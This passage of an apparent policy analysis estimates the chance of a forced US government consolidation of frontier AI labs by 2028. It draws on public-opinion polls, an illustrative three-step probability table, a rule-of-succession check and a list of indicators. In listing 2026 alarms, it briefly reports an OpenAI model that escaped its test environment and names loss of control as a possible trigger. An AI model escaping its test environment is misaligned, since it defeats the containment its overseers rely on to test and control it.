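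The Verasight results come from The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* and InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*, which paraphrase the questions. The 2025 results come from Napolitan News Service (2025) and The Washington Times (2025).

Sampling error in polls of this size is only two or three percentage points, so it can't explain the gap between 23% and 69%. Some opinions may have changed in ten months, but the two 2025 polls, taken within days of each other, also gave very different answers. People seem to dislike government ownership in the abstract but like it when the question mentions a return for taxpayers. Support for the stock transfer fell only to 64% when the question mentioned Sanders, according to TechRadar.

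Voters who support a fund that shares the profits may not support officials running a lab. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) reports a more relevant poll, in which far more Democratic voters supported public "ownership and operation" of AI than opposed it. But an advocate of public ownership commissioned that poll, and it provides no evidence about Republicans. Napolitan also found that voters wanted the government to sell its Intel stock as quickly as possible, by 43% to 32%.

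Public demand for control is clearer. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Voters also now see Big Tech as a greater threat than big government, by 52% to 47% (Fox News, *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*). In 2019, 58% saw big government as the greater threat and 35% Big Tech. A president who took over a lab might therefore face less public resistance than Americans' traditional suspicion of government would suggest.

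### A rough estimate

Splitting a forced consolidation into three steps and multiplying their probabilities can show where people disagree. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

1. By the end of 2028, an attack, a theft or a loss of control is serious enough to make the White House consider taking over frontier development.
2. The president chooses to force the labs into one project instead of using milder measures.
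3. The project survives in practice. A year later it is still running and training competitive models, despite lawsuits, resignations and arguments over money.

The numbers below are illustrative. They stand for two kinds of reader, and nobody has measured them.

| | Expects a takeover | Doubts a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a trigger | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that the president then chooses compulsion | 50% | 10% |
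| Chance that the project survives | 60% | 30% |
| All three | 24% | 1.2% |

The believer's estimate is 20 times the doubter's, and they disagree most about whether the president would choose compulsion. If the doubter accepted only the believer's figure for that step, the doubter's estimate would rise from 1.2% to 6%. Accepting only the believer's figure for the trigger, or only the one for survival, would raise it to 2.4%.

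This result depends on the numbers chosen, but there is good reason to expect the two sides to disagree most about what the president would choose. Both can see that frightening incidents happen and know that courts and resignations could cause trouble, but they have very little evidence about what a president would do after a true disaster.

The events of 2026 provide a crude check. Officials or members of Congress reacted to at least three alarms: the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, the weakness in Fable 5, and the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment. The responses included a voluntary review, a temporary export restriction and a kill-switch bill, and none involved merging the labs. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a chance from a few cases, adds one imaginary success and one failure to the record. With no mergers in three cases, it gives a 1/5, or 20%, chance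 that the response to the next alarm would involve one.

If both readers used 20% for the president's choice, their estimates would be 9.6% and 2.4%, which differ by only a factor of four. That range seems reasonable for a forced consolidation by the end of 2028, though there is little evidence to support it. The alarms of 2026 were small compared with the disaster Aschenbrenner has in mind, and a president might react very differently to thousands of deaths.

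The calculation also leaves out a project that the labs join willingly. Aschenbrenner expected something close to this, and a company that needed a rescue might also agree to it. If there were a separate 5% chance of a willing merger, the doubter's total would rise from 1.2% to about 6%, and most of that would involve no compulsion. Someone who thinks a seizure is very unlikely therefore has good reason to pay close attention to what the companies propose.

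### What would change the estimate

Proof that China had stolen the weights of a leading American model, or an attack that killed many people with a model's help, would make a trigger much more likely and might itself be one. The chance should fall if labs report honestly to Michael's system for a year and the worst incident is no more serious than another batch of visa applications.

The task force's work in February will give some evidence about the president's choice. Another round of pledges would suggest that Trump still prefers persuasion. A request to Congress for chips to train a government frontier model would be a strong sign that he does not, and an order under the Defense Production Act moving computing power from several labs to one would be an even stronger sign. If Congress passed one of the three bills, a takeover might become less likely, because a president who can lawfully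 block a dangerous model has less reason to take over the company that made it.

A project would be more likely to survive if Congress authorized and funded it, or if the labs automated enough of their research that resignations no longer did much damage. It would be less likely to survive if the full D.C. Circuit reheard Anthropic's case and gave the Pentagon less deference than the panel did, or if many employees resigned from a lab working under government orders.
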